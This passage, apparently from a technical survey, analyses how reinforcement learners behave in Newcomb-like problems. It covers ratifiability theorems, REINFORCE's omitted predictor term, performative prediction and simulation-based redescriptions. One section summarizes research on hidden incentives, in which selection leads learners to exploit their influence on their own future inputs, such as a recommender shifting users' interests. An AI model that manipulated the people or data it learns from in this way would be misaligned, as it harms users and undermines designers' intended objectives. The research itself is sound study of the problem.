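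Their Theorem 2 applies to learners that are greedy and accurate in the limit. Greedy in the limit means that the probability of taking an action whose estimated value is clearly below the best falls to zero. Accurate in the limit means that if the policy converges, the value estimates converge to the true values under the limit policy. If such a learner's policy converges, the limit policy must be ratifiable in every state that the learner keeps visiting.

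To see why, suppose the limiting policy still takes action a with positive probability, although action b is worth more under that policy. The estimated value of b eventually exceeds that of a by a fixed margin. If the learner is greedy in the limit, the probability of a then approaches zero, which contradicts the supposition.

The accuracy condition holds for Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa (which averages over possible next actions instead of sampling one) if each state has its own entries, the learner never stops exploring, its learning rates shrink suitably, and payoffs and transitions vary continuously with the policy. The theorem also applies to function approximators such as neural networks if their estimates become accurate.

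In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. It earns 5, the lowest return of any policy, while always one-boxing earns 10. A softmax learner values two-boxing 5 higher than one-boxing, whatever its probability p of one-boxing, so at a fixed temperature τ its equilibrium is p = 1/(1 + e^(5/τ)). By direct calculation, it one-boxes 27% of the time and earns 6.34 at a temperature of 5, but one-boxes less than 1% of the time and earns 5.03 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature moves this learner further from the optimal policy of always one-boxing, whereas it brought the driver closer to his planning optimum.

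The result depends on continued exploration. Bell and colleagues also prove a version for learners whose value estimates need to be accurate only for the actions they keep taking. The policy these learners converge to only has to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so a learner that one-boxes early and then stops trying two-boxing can keep one-boxing.

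Even weak ratifiability can rule out the best policy. In one of the paper's examples, the payoff falls steeply as the policy moves away from an even mixture of two actions, and one action always yields 1 more than the other. The best policy takes the higher-payoff action with probability 0.505. No learner covered by either theorem can converge to this policy, because the two actions have unequal values under it.

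### Death in Damascus and a game against a copy

Ratifiability doesn't always conflict with the planning optimum. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has already chosen a city by predicting where he will be. If he decides on either city, his decision is evidence that he should have picked the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has no ratifiable option under causal decision theory unless he can toss a coin whose result Death can't predict.

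In the version by Bell and colleagues, Death knows the man's probabilities but not which city he will draw, and survival is worth 10. If the man goes to Damascus with probability x, going to Damascus is worth 10(1 − x) and going to Aleppo is worth 10x. These values are equal only at x = ½, so this is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, since the return, 20x(1 − x), reaches its maximum of 5 at x = ½.

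The two standards agree because the payoffs are symmetric. The man survives equally well if he is in Damascus and Death is in Aleppo, or the other way round. A small change in x therefore has the same effect through his action as through Death's prediction. A learner that measures only the effect through the action gets the right sign but only half the slope of the return. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding effects are −5 and +10, so this learner gets the sign wrong.

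Symmetric payoffs don't guarantee a good result, though. In the Coordination Game, the agent plays against an opponent who draws from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. If the policy chooses a with probability x, a is worth 2x and b is worth 1 − x. There are three ratifiable policies: always a, worth 2; always b, worth 1; and a with probability 1/3, worth 2/3. The mixture has the lowest return of any policy. A learner is unlikely to stay there, because a is worth more than b when x is above 1/3 and less when x is below. But a learner that starts with mostly b can settle on always b, much as the driver on the 1-0-2 road could settle on always exiting.

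Theorem 3 shows that a ratifiable policy exists whenever payoffs and transitions vary continuously with the policy. The proof maps each policy to the set of policies that use only the actions that are best under the original policy. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it ratifiable.

Without continuity, a ratifiable policy may not exist. Suppose Death reads the man's exact probabilities and goes to the city he is more likely to choose, or to Damascus if the probabilities are equal. Whatever the man's policy, the city Death avoids is strictly better for him, so a ratifiable policy would have to choose that city with certainty. But then Death would go there too, so no policy is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic in many cases, because a predictor who can't extract exact probabilities from a program's code can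 still estimate them by running it repeatedly.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. For example, an ε-greedy learner, which takes its preferred action except when exploring, can't converge in Death in Damascus because the only possible limit is an even mixture, which it never plays.

A softmax learner can maintain a mixed policy, but the outcome depends on how quickly its temperature falls. Bell and colleagues tested this in a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If x is now the probability of going to Aleppo, then going to Aleppo is worth 10 − 5x and going to Damascus is worth 10x, which are equal at x = 2/3. The return is 20x − 15x², five times the driver's 4p − 3p², so the ratifiable policy is again optimal.

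In the experiments, the temperature at step n was n^(−c), so a larger c means faster cooling. Each value of c was tested with 20,000 learners, or 510,000 on a finer grid between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success rate had a kink. A run counted as converged if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 steps. Aleppo's true value is 6.67 at the optimum and 5 for a learner that always goes there, so this threshold separates learners that found the optimal mixture from those stuck on Aleppo. Learners converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough.

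Slow cooling doesn't always ensure convergence. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action case, the Repellor Problem, in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges. Each action's reward includes the policy's probability of taking the next action in a cycle. When all three probabilities are at least ¼, each action also gets a bonus that grows with its own probability. The only ratifiable policy mixes the actions evenly. Near that policy, an action that becomes slightly more likely also gets a slightly higher reward, so the learner moves further away. By direct calculation, the even mixture is also the best policy, with a return of about 2.03, while no policy that gives some action a probability of ¼ or less has a return above 1/3.

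Their other example is loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent again samples its action from the learner's own policy. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners don't converge in this game. Their evidence is a plot of five runs in which the policy keeps changing. Five runs of an ε-greedy learner also cycled through the three actions, staying with each for longer and longer.

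The learner benefits from failing to converge in this game. A policy that always plays rock meets an opponent who always plays rock, so every round is a draw. The only ratifiable policy is the even mixture, which wins and loses equally often and averages −3, the worst return available. An ε-greedy learner with 1% exploration, as in the experiment, never settles on an action. But if it mostly sticks to one action at a time, it averages about −0.09 by direct calculation.

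Similar results are well known in game theory. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the other's past actions. If fictitious play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it can fail to converge.

### How often each action is taken

Even if a policy never converges, the share of steps on which the learner takes each action may approach a limit. Bell and colleagues prove three conditions that such limits must satisfy. Their proof covers single-state problems and applies to learners that become almost deterministic, such as ε-greedy with shrinking exploration.

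- Theorem 7: All actions with a positive long-run share must be equally good, when each is judged under the policy of always taking it.
- Theorem 8: If several actions have a positive share, then while the learner is mostly taking any one of them, some other action must look at least as good. Otherwise the learner could stay with that action for ever.
- Theorem 9: Suppose the learner keeps trying an action whose share falls to zero, and nearly always tries it while following one of the common actions. Then either the rare action looks no better than the common ones alongside at least one of them, or it is worse than they are when taken all the time.

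In Death in Damascus, these conditions permit an even split between the cities. A learner can produce that split by preferring one city for a while and then the other, but this makes it easy for Death to predict. With 5% exploration, such a learner earns an average return of 0.95, while the optimal policy of tossing a fresh coin each day earns 5.

In Newcomb's problem, Theorem 7 rules out a lasting split between one-boxing and two-boxing, because always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. But Theorem 9 allows two-boxing to become rare, even though it looks better whenever the learner tries it, because it is worse when the learner always does it. An ε-greedy learner could therefore one-box nearly always without its policy ever converging.

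Direct calculation shows that this can happen. When a learner with small, constant update steps and 5% exploration starts out preferring one-boxing, its occasional two-boxing yields about 15, so its estimate for two-boxing rises until it exceeds the estimate for one-boxing. The learner then switches to two-boxing, the predictor expects this, and the payoff drops to about 5, which quickly lowers the estimate for two-boxing. The estimate for one-boxing hardly changes during this phase because the learner rarely one-boxes, so the learner soon switches back. On average, it prefers one-boxing in about 94% of runs and receives a payoff of 9.47. With 1% exploration, the figures are 99% and 9.90.

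The same learner does badly if it initially prefers two-boxing and both estimates start at zero. Two-boxing then yields about 5 and exploratory one-boxing almost nothing, so the learner never switches. With 5% exploration, it earns 5.25. A softmax learner with small enough updates and a low temperature ends up two-boxing from either start. When its estimates become equal, p can stay at an intermediate value. Both actions then yield less than their estimates, so the estimates fall together until the one for two-boxing is higher.

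Value-based learners can't converge to one-boxing if they keep exploring and their values become accurate, but a learner whose policy keeps switching can still one-box nearly all the time.

### Predicting the action instead of the policy

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the theorem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) trained a Sarsa learner on a version of Newcomb's problem, and it learned the equivalent of one-boxing when the predictor was accurate enough.

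In their scenario, two oil wells are leaking on the sea floor. A robot can repair one or leave it, and a human in a submarine has the same choice for the other. They can't communicate. The robot's payoffs are −2,000 if both repair, −4,000 if only the robot does, −1,000 if only the human does, and −3,000 if neither does. These are Bell and colleagues' Newcomb payoffs multiplied by 200 and reduced by 4,000, with repairing replacing one-boxing. Since the payoffs differ only in scale, the two studies' different outcomes come from how they model the predictor.

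Meyer and colleagues fixed the probability q that the prediction of the robot's action is correct. Repairing is then worth −2,000q − 4,000(1 − q) and not repairing is worth −3,000q − 1,000(1 − q), so repairing is better when q is above 0.75. (They also describe q as the probability that the other party repairs. If that probability didn't depend on the robot's action, not repairing would be better by 1,000 at every value of q.) They ran the learner for 10,000 steps at each value of q, with 10% exploration, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The learner switched from not repairing to repairing near 0.75, and at the threshold it chose more or less at random. A learner that averaged past payoffs matched the calculated solution even more closely.

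With this kind of predictor, a learner can discover the benefit of one-boxing by exploring. Whenever the robot repairs, the prediction matches that action with probability q, even if the robot almost never repairs. In Bell and colleagues' version, a habitual two-boxer who tries one-boxing finds an empty box, because the predictor responded to the habit. They note that a predictor with fixed accuracy about actions makes Newcomb's problem an ordinary Markov decision process, where the usual guarantees for value-based learning apply. They consider their version more realistic for AI, since a program can draw its actions pseudo-randomly while others work out the probabilities from its source code.

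The predictor's accuracy matters much less than what the predictor predicts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) models a predictor that reads the policy imperfectly. One-boxing yields 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and 0 if it expects two-boxing, while two-boxing yields 11 and 1 in the same cases. One-boxing is the best policy when the accuracy is above 0.55. But under any given policy, two-boxing is worth 1 more than one-boxing, even if the predictor is perfect, so it remains the only ratifiable policy. The paper's agent one-boxes above the threshold because it compares whole policies. It knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the experiment tests its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

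### When the values are not accurate

Theorem 2 assumes a learner's values become accurate. Bell and colleagues assume the agent can see which state it is in, and leave imperfect memory to later work. When several hidden states share an entry, a bootstrapping learner can converge to the wrong values, because it values its next step at an average over those states. The argument for Theorem 2 then shows only that the limiting policy is best according to the learner's estimates. That policy may not be ratifiable under the true values, which is how a one-step learner on the driver's road can settle at p = 1/3. Switching to full returns helps the driver but not a learner in Newcomb's problem, where the values are already correct.

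In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) use the difference between one-step and full-return estimates to test for hidden states. They prove that this difference is zero in every Markov decision process, and almost always non-zero in a broad class of problems where observations hide part of the state. They also trained agents with memory to reduce the difference as well as to earn reward. These agents often did better than agents trained only to earn reward, and never did worse. The test can't detect the difficulty in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, because each run ends after one decision. There is no next estimate to bootstrap from, so both methods give the same values.

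## Policy gradients and selection among whole policies in Newcomb's problem

A value-based learner that keeps exploring can't settle on one-boxing, because it compares the two actions while treating the prediction as fixed. REINFORCE doesn't need action values, but its average update in Newcomb's problem still favors two-boxing, even though expected return rises with the probability of one-boxing. For the absent-minded driver, its average update is exactly the slope of expected return.

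### The term that REINFORCE leaves out

With the payoffs from the previous section, an agent that one-boxes with probability p averages 10p when it one-boxes and 5 + 10p when it two-boxes. Its expected return is J(p) = 5 + 5p, which has a slope of +5 everywhere. The score-function gradient is instead −5, because one-boxing contributes p × (1/p) × 10p = 10p and two-boxing contributes −(5 + 10p).

The derivation of REINFORCE drops the environment's moves from the log-probability of a run because it assumes they don't depend on the policy's parameters. This assumption fails in Newcomb's problem because the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, which does depend on those parameters. The table includes the derivative term that this derivation omits.

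| Action and prediction | Probability | Payoff | Slope of log-probability: action | Slope of log-probability: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, predicted one-box | p² | 10 | 1/p | 1/p |
| One-box, predicted two-box | p(1 − p) | 0 | 1/p | −1/(1 − p) |
| Two-box, predicted one-box | p(1 − p) | 15 | −1/(1 − p) | 1/p |
| Two-box, predicted two-box | (1 − p)² | 5 | −1/(1 − p) | −1/(1 − p) |

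Multiplying probability, payoff and slope in each row, then adding the rows, gives −5 for the actions and +10 for the predictions, which sum to the true slope of +5. This is a direct calculation, not a published result. Bell and colleagues analysed only value-based learners and listed policy-gradient methods as future work.

For any single decision whose expected payoff r(a, π) depends on the policy π as well as the action a, the product rule gives

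∇J = E[ r(a, π) · ∇ log π(a) ] + E[ ∇r(a, π) ].

REINFORCE estimates only the expectation containing log π. This is enough for the driver because his payoffs don't depend on his policy, so the second expectation is zero. In Newcomb's problem, the second expectation is the +10 missing from REINFORCE's estimate.

The error is large enough to reverse the direction of learning. A softmax learner that starts out one-boxing 90% of the time, with a step size of 1, moves on average to 85%, 75%, 55%, 26% and 12% over its first five updates, and its expected return falls from 9.5 to 5.6. More data would only make the estimate of −5 more precise. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because it leaves the average update unchanged.

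With one decision, the average update is zero only when all the actions the current policy uses are equally good under that policy. Any mixture that a policy-gradient learner settles on is therefore at least weakly ratifiable, and Newcomb's problem has no such mixture. In Death in Damascus, the omission only halves the slope, as it did for value-based learners, so REINFORCE still reaches the even mixture.

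### Comparing total returns

A learner can avoid the problem by changing the policy slightly and measuring the change in total return. Suppose it one-boxes with probability 0.6 for a while and then with probability 0.4. The average returns are 8 and 7, and dividing the difference by 0.2 gives the correct slope of +5. This requires no information about the predictor. Repeated steps in the direction of higher return lead the learner to always one-box.

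The method is noisy because individual payoffs under these two policies have a standard deviation of about 5.5. The learner needs roughly 240 runs of each policy before the expected difference of 1 is twice its standard error. Comparing always one-boxing with always two-boxing takes only one run of each, because a perfect predictor makes both payoffs certain.

The measured slope also depends on how far the predictor responds to the temporary change in policy. If it responds only to the learner's usual policy, both trials face the same chance of a full box, and the slope is −5 again. If the prediction moves by a share k of each change in p, the slope is −5 + 10k, which favours one-boxing only when k is above ½. A learner that tries a new policy every day against a predictor that updates once a month would mostly measure each policy's payoff under predictions based on earlier policies. Comparing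 whole policies works only if each policy is tested against the predictions it would face in long-term use.

### Retraining when the world responds

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same gap under the name "performativity". *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a model's performative risk as its expected loss on the data that arise once people have responded to the model. A developer might try to lower this risk by repeated risk minimisation: fitting a model to the current data, deploying it, collecting the resulting data, and fitting again. If the process settles, the final model is performatively stable, meaning that no other model better fits the data that the final model brings about. But a different model might bring about data that are easier to predict, so a stable model need not have the lowest performative risk, and the model with the lowest risk need not be stable.

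For a single decision, a performatively stable policy is a ratifiable one. Suppose a developer deploys a program that always one-boxes, so the opaque box is always full. Retraining on that data produces a program that two-boxes, because two-boxing pays 15 when the box is full and one-boxing pays only 10. Once the new program is deployed, the box is always empty, so the return falls to 5, half of what it was before retraining. Further retraining still favors two-boxing, since one-boxing would now pay 0. In Death in Damascus, retraining sends the man to whichever city Death has just avoided, and Death then goes there too, so the process cycles forever.

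*Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere) and the data respond only mildly to the model. Under these conditions, the stable model's performative risk is also close to the minimum. If any condition fails, retraining may never converge. With the prediction fixed, the payoff in Newcomb's problem is linear in p, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

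In 2023, Mandal and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, with rewards and transitions that both depend on the deployed policy. They showed that a stable policy can remain a fixed distance from the optimal one. Several groups then extended the retraining method to gradually adjusting environments, large state spaces, contaminated data and several competing agents. Chen and Huang (2025) observe in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that all of this work aims for stable policies, and they give an algorithm that aims for the optimal one.

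Chen and Huang's algorithm estimates the full gradient, including the environment's response, by comparing the returns of two nearby policies, each in the environment it produces. It then moves the policy part of the way towards the one with the highest value under this estimate. They prove that the number of steps needed grows only polynomially, and in their experiments the algorithm finds better policies than repeated retraining. The proof requires that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy and that every policy visits every state often enough.

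It also requires a regulariser, an extra term in the objective that here rewards random behaviour. The regulariser must be strong compared with the environment's response to the policy. Every stationary point is then optimal, so a gradient method can't get stuck at a suboptimal policy.

The Coordination Game shows what this condition buys and what it costs. The return there is 2x² + (1 − x)², where x is the probability of choosing a, and a learner that follows the true slope from below x = 1/3 ends at always b, worth 1 instead of 2. If the objective also includes 1.5 times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, there is only one stationary point left, at x ≈ 0.91. The learner now gets there from any start, but earns 1.66 instead of 2. The optimum that Chen and Huang guarantee is likewise the optimum of the regularised objective. (The figures for this game are direct calculations.)

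With the same kind of regulariser, the stable and optimal policies in Newcomb's problem differ. For a regulariser of weight λ, retraining settles at a one-boxing probability of 1/(1 + e^(5/λ)), while the regularised optimum is 1/(1 + e^(−5/λ)). These are 27% and 73% at λ = 5, and 0.7% and 99.3% at λ = 1. Increasing λ brings the two policies closer together only by moving both towards a one-boxing probability of 50%.

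### Selection among types

Evolution selects among whole policies by their total returns, without estimating a gradient. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, model a population of predictors randomly matched with a population of agents whose choices they predict. Some agents take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility, so they one-box, while others ignore it and two-box. The predictors can observe each agent's type, and evolution favours the one-boxers.

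With the payoffs used here, a recognised one-boxer earns 10 and a recognised two-boxer earns 5. If the number of offspring is proportional to payoff, the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers doubles every generation. Starting from 1% of the population, one-boxers are a majority after seven generations and make up over 99% after fourteen.

As with small changes to a policy, the result depends on what the predictor can observe. If predictors know only that a share x of the population one-boxes, and so predict that each agent one-boxes with probability x, one-boxers earn 10x and two-boxers earn 5 + 10x. Two-boxers then have more offspring in every generation, even though the average payoff falls as they spread. Selection favors one-boxing only to the extent that the benefit goes to the agents that one-box.

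In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that a single agent following the law of effect ends up acting as evidential decision theory recommends. Such an agent repeats choices that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial. The average reward that has followed an option estimates the expected reward given that option, which is what evidential decision theory maximises.

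Bell and colleagues reconcile this with the results on value-based learning. Q-learning also repeats what has been followed by high rewards, but they point out that learners can differ in what they assign values to. In work such as Oesterheld's, the learner assigns values to whatever it chooses, which may be a whole policy. Bell and colleagues' own learners choose a policy but assign values to the actions drawn from it.

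The average payoff of each action can still favour one-boxing while the policy is changing. Suppose a learner one-boxes with probability 0.9 on half its days and 0.1 on the other half, and the predictor knows which kind of day it is. One-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing 14 on 0.9 days, and they are worth 1 and 6 on 0.1 days, so two-boxing is 5 better on both. But the average payoff over all days is 8.2 for one-boxing and 6.8 for two-boxing, because most one-boxing happens on days when the box is probably full. If the learner responds by using 0.9 every day, one-boxing loses this advantage, because from then on it averages 9 and two-boxing averages 14.

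### Hidden incentives in population-based training

In the Newcomb examples, one-boxing is the desirable result. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the opposite case, where the designer wants a learner to ignore its influence on its own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger et al. call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and they tested whether changing the training method could reveal it.

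In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't observe. That action stands in for the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. Multiplying each reward by 10 and adding 10 gives the Newcomb payoffs in the last column of the table.

| Previous action | Present action | Reward | Matching Newcomb payoff |
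|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 | 10 |
| Cooperate | Defect | ½ | 15 |
| Defect | Cooperate | −1 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | −½ | 5 |

The learner was REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so it credited each action only with the reward on the same step. By direct calculation, its average slope with respect to the probability of cooperating is −½. This omits the effect of cooperating on later rewards, which adds +1, so the true slope of long-run reward is +½. Krueger and colleagues wanted short-sighted behaviour, so a learner passed the test if it defected, which plain REINFORCE almost always did.

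They then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and an outer loop selects among them. After every interval of T steps, the outer loop ranked the learners only by their reward on the interval's last step. It replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their policy parameters, and randomly adjusted the learning rates. The populations had 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, although neither the reward nor the short-sighted inner learner had changed.

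Selection over many steps explains part of this, since cooperators benefit from their earlier cooperation. But the effect also appeared at T = 1, when the outer loop receives just one reward between replacements. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploited a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so its present reward tends to be higher.

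They illustrate this with five cooperators, one of which begins to defect. The defector earns ½, and the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. On the next step the new copy earns ½ while the original defector drops to −½. Following the example further by hand, both defectors then earn −½ on every step, less than the cooperators' 0, and selection removes them one after the other. (The example leaves out the inner learner, which keeps pushing towards defection.)

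Two control experiments distinguished between the explanations. In one, the outer loop was itself a REINFORCE learner that maximised the total reward over each interval. It produced cooperation only when T exceeded 1, as expected from a longer horizon alone.

The other control was Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, 10% exploration and no outer loop. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and the cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. In the cooperative runs, the Q-values of both actions stayed close to −0.07. When the learner defected, the Q-values were about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. This looks like the switching that made the ε-greedy learner in the previous section mostly one-box.

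The Q-learning result, however, appeared only when the experimenters set the first state to "cooperate" and gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −½. Without this kind of start, the learner always ended up defecting.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment on every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive. The individual predictor now bases its predictions on other members of the population, and a learner's relative success again falls as it cooperates more. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, except with 10 learners and T = 1, where cooperation still reached 20%. With swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time.

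Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and trained 20 learners to predict clicks, with and without selection every 10 steps. Selection for accuracy made the predictions improve faster, but also caused faster and larger changes in users' interests and in who used the service. When compared at equal accuracy, learners trained with selection caused more change only above about 60% accuracy. Context swapping didn't reduce this extra change, perhaps because the copies of the environment become different and no longer reward the same behaviour. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so it shows that selection can exploit such an influence, but not how strong the effect is in real recommenders.

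### An agent that scores every policy on a grid

The infra-Bayesian agent built by Aryal and colleagues compares policies by calculating their values instead of trying them out. It divides the range of action probabilities into a finite grid, evaluates every policy on the grid, and draws its action from the best one. When it can't assign probabilities to the possible models of its environment, it values a policy by its lowest expected payoff under any of those models.

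Each model consists of a scaled probability distribution over histories and a fixed offset. A policy's value under the model is the scale times its expected return, plus the offset. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the return it had expected from them to the offset, whereas a standard Bayesian update would discard it. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its initial comparison of policies. With a single model, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

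In this version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor of accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. Raising p lowers expected reward at a rate of 1 through the action and raises it at a rate of 10(2α − 1) through the prediction. The true slope is therefore 20α − 11, so one-boxing is optimal when α is above 0.55. A score-function learner would estimate the slope as −1 at every accuracy and always learn to two-box. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent matched the best achievable reward in Newcomb's problem and chose optimally in Death in Damascus and the Coordination Game.

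The worst-case rule seems to contribute nothing to these successes. Because the agent knows from the start how the environment works, it has only one model to consider, and maximizing expected value over the same grid would give the same policy.

The worst-case rule does affect the agent's behaviour in a separate learning experiment with two slot-machine arms, where in some worlds the better arm carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds had this trap, a greedy Bayesian agent that assigned the trap a 1% probability suffered the loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret, the expected shortfall from the best policy, to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian agent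 with the correct probability.

The implementation handles only problems with a single state, a finite number of outcomes and a small set of models. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states, large model classes and neural networks to later work. The grid would also be an obstacle in larger problems, because ten two-way decisions with 11 possible probabilities each already give about 26 billion policies to score.

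Bell and colleagues also mention training a model to predict expected return from the policy itself. In principle, a learner could use such a model to improve its policy while accounting for the predictor's response, because the predicted return would include the effect of that response. The model would still need experience of how the environment responds to different policies, and Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this would be.

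## Predictors and testers that run the policy in advance

A policy-gradient learner goes wrong in Newcomb's problem because its update leaves out the predictor's response to the policy. But a predictor can run the program in advance to see what it will do. If the program can't tell this trial run from the real choice, the trial is another decision by the same policy, and Newcomb's problem becomes an imperfect-recall problem like the absent-minded driver's.

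### Two decisions instead of one

Suppose the predictor runs the policy once and puts 10 in the opaque box if that run one-boxes. The policy then runs again on the real boxes, where two-boxing adds 5. The simulated and real instances receive the same observation, so they belong to one information set, and every episode passes through it twice. Each instance independently one-boxes with probability p. The opaque box is therefore full with probability p, as in Bell and colleagues' version, and the expected return is again 5 + 5p.

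One-boxing in the simulation adds 10 to the payoff, and one-boxing in the real choice subtracts 5. A score-function update that credits both decisions with the final payoff therefore has an average slope of 10 − 5 = +5, which trains the learner to one-box. An update that credits only the real decision has an average slope of −5 and trains the learner to two-box. The +10 that REINFORCE omitted in the previous section is the credit for the simulated decision. A learner can recover it without a model of the predictor, as long as its training data include the simulated decision together with the payoff that followed.

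Recording the simulated decision doesn't help if the training system never credits it with the payoff. If the system logs the simulation as a separate run with a return of zero, that run adds nothing to the slope, which stays at −5. If it logs both decisions as consecutive steps of one run but omits the outer discount, the slope is 10γ − 5, so the learner two-boxes whenever γ is below ½.

Bootstrapping causes the same problem. The next observation looks the same whatever the simulated instance does, so a one-step learner gives the same value to both of the simulated instance's actions. The only difference is then the 5 from two-boxing in the real choice. Mixing in the full return with weight λ restores 10λ of the simulated decision's effect, so one-boxing gets the higher value only if λ is above ½.

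### Could the agent be the simulation?

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies the same idea as a question about rational belief. An agent who thinks she might be the simulation has a causal reason to one-box, since her choice may fill the box. With the traditional payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, and equal credence in being simulated and real, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more in expectation than two-boxing. With payoffs of 10 and 5, one-boxing is better only if her credence in being the simulation is above 1/3.

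Whether she has that credence can depend on her belief rule. In one of their examples, a predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads, which makes it 75% accurate. The agent's credence in being the simulation is 1/3 under thirding and 1/4 under halving. With payoffs of 10 and 5, one-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected returns at this accuracy, and a causal reasoner who uses thirding is correctly indifferent. By direct calculation, a causal reasoner who uses double halving two-boxes until the accuracy reaches 83%, although one-boxing is the better policy above 75%.

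Many predictors and lookalikes don't run the agent's policy at all. Cooper and colleagues ask whether one can redescribe any Newcomb-like problem as though they did, so that causal reasoning with thirding always permits the planning optimum. Their main example is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma with two twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, whatever her twin does. Theodora faces the choice twice, with no memory of the first time, and Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora cooperates on both occasions. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

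F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, on each occasion, she ran Dorothea's policy three times, then copied the majority action with probability 5/6 and took the other action with probability 1/6. The policy would then run seven times, six of them in simulation, so a thirder in Dorothea's position gives herself a 1/7 chance of being the real Dorothea. Her expected return is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which is highest at p ≈ 0.88. This policy passes the causal/thirding test, but so do always defecting and p ≈ 0.36, the worst policy available. By direct calculation, the expected return is 2.19 at p ≈ 0.88, 2.08 for always defecting and 1.68 at p ≈ 0.36.

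### How far the redescription goes

An exact redescription needs a response that some finite number of simulated runs could produce. Cooper and colleagues show that this requires F to be a polynomial in the action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. Some simple responses can't be produced this way, such as acting with probability 4p(1 − p). The predictor would have to always act when p is ½ and never act when p is 0. But at p = ½, all its simulated runs might happen to defect, and it then couldn't distinguish the policy from one that always defects.

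Two weaker constructions cover more cases. If F is continuous, it can be approximated by a predictor that runs the policy N times and responds to the observed frequencies. The approximation becomes arbitrarily close as N grows, and some sequence of causal/thirding policies for the approximate problems approaches the planning optimum. If F is differentiable, the simulations only need to reproduce its response to small changes in the current policy. The agent then treats her policy as evidence about which simulations exist, but not as their cause.

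The most general construction, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding, does not use simulations. It weights each decision point by the expected number of visits, as thirding does, and also by how strongly behaviour there responds to the agent's policy. In a second version of the twins' problem, the best policy is to always cooperate, and Dorothea's credence in being herself is 1/6. By cooperating, she loses 2 in that case and gains an expected 0.6 in the others, so her expected net gain is 1/6.

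With these beliefs and any differentiable response, the policies that pass the causal test are exactly the stationary points of expected return. The same equivalence held for exact copies in the driver's problem. Because of this equivalence, a learner that follows the true slope, such as one that compares total returns, stops at policies that have a causal justification.

One could object that the weights reproduce the slope because Cooper and colleagues chose them for that purpose, and that someone whose brain a predictor has scanned has little reason to think she might be the scan. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps treat anything certain to act as she does as an exact copy of herself. Their suggestion is more persuasive when the predictor runs the agent's program than when it relies on a loose resemblance.

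### Jumps and shared coin tosses

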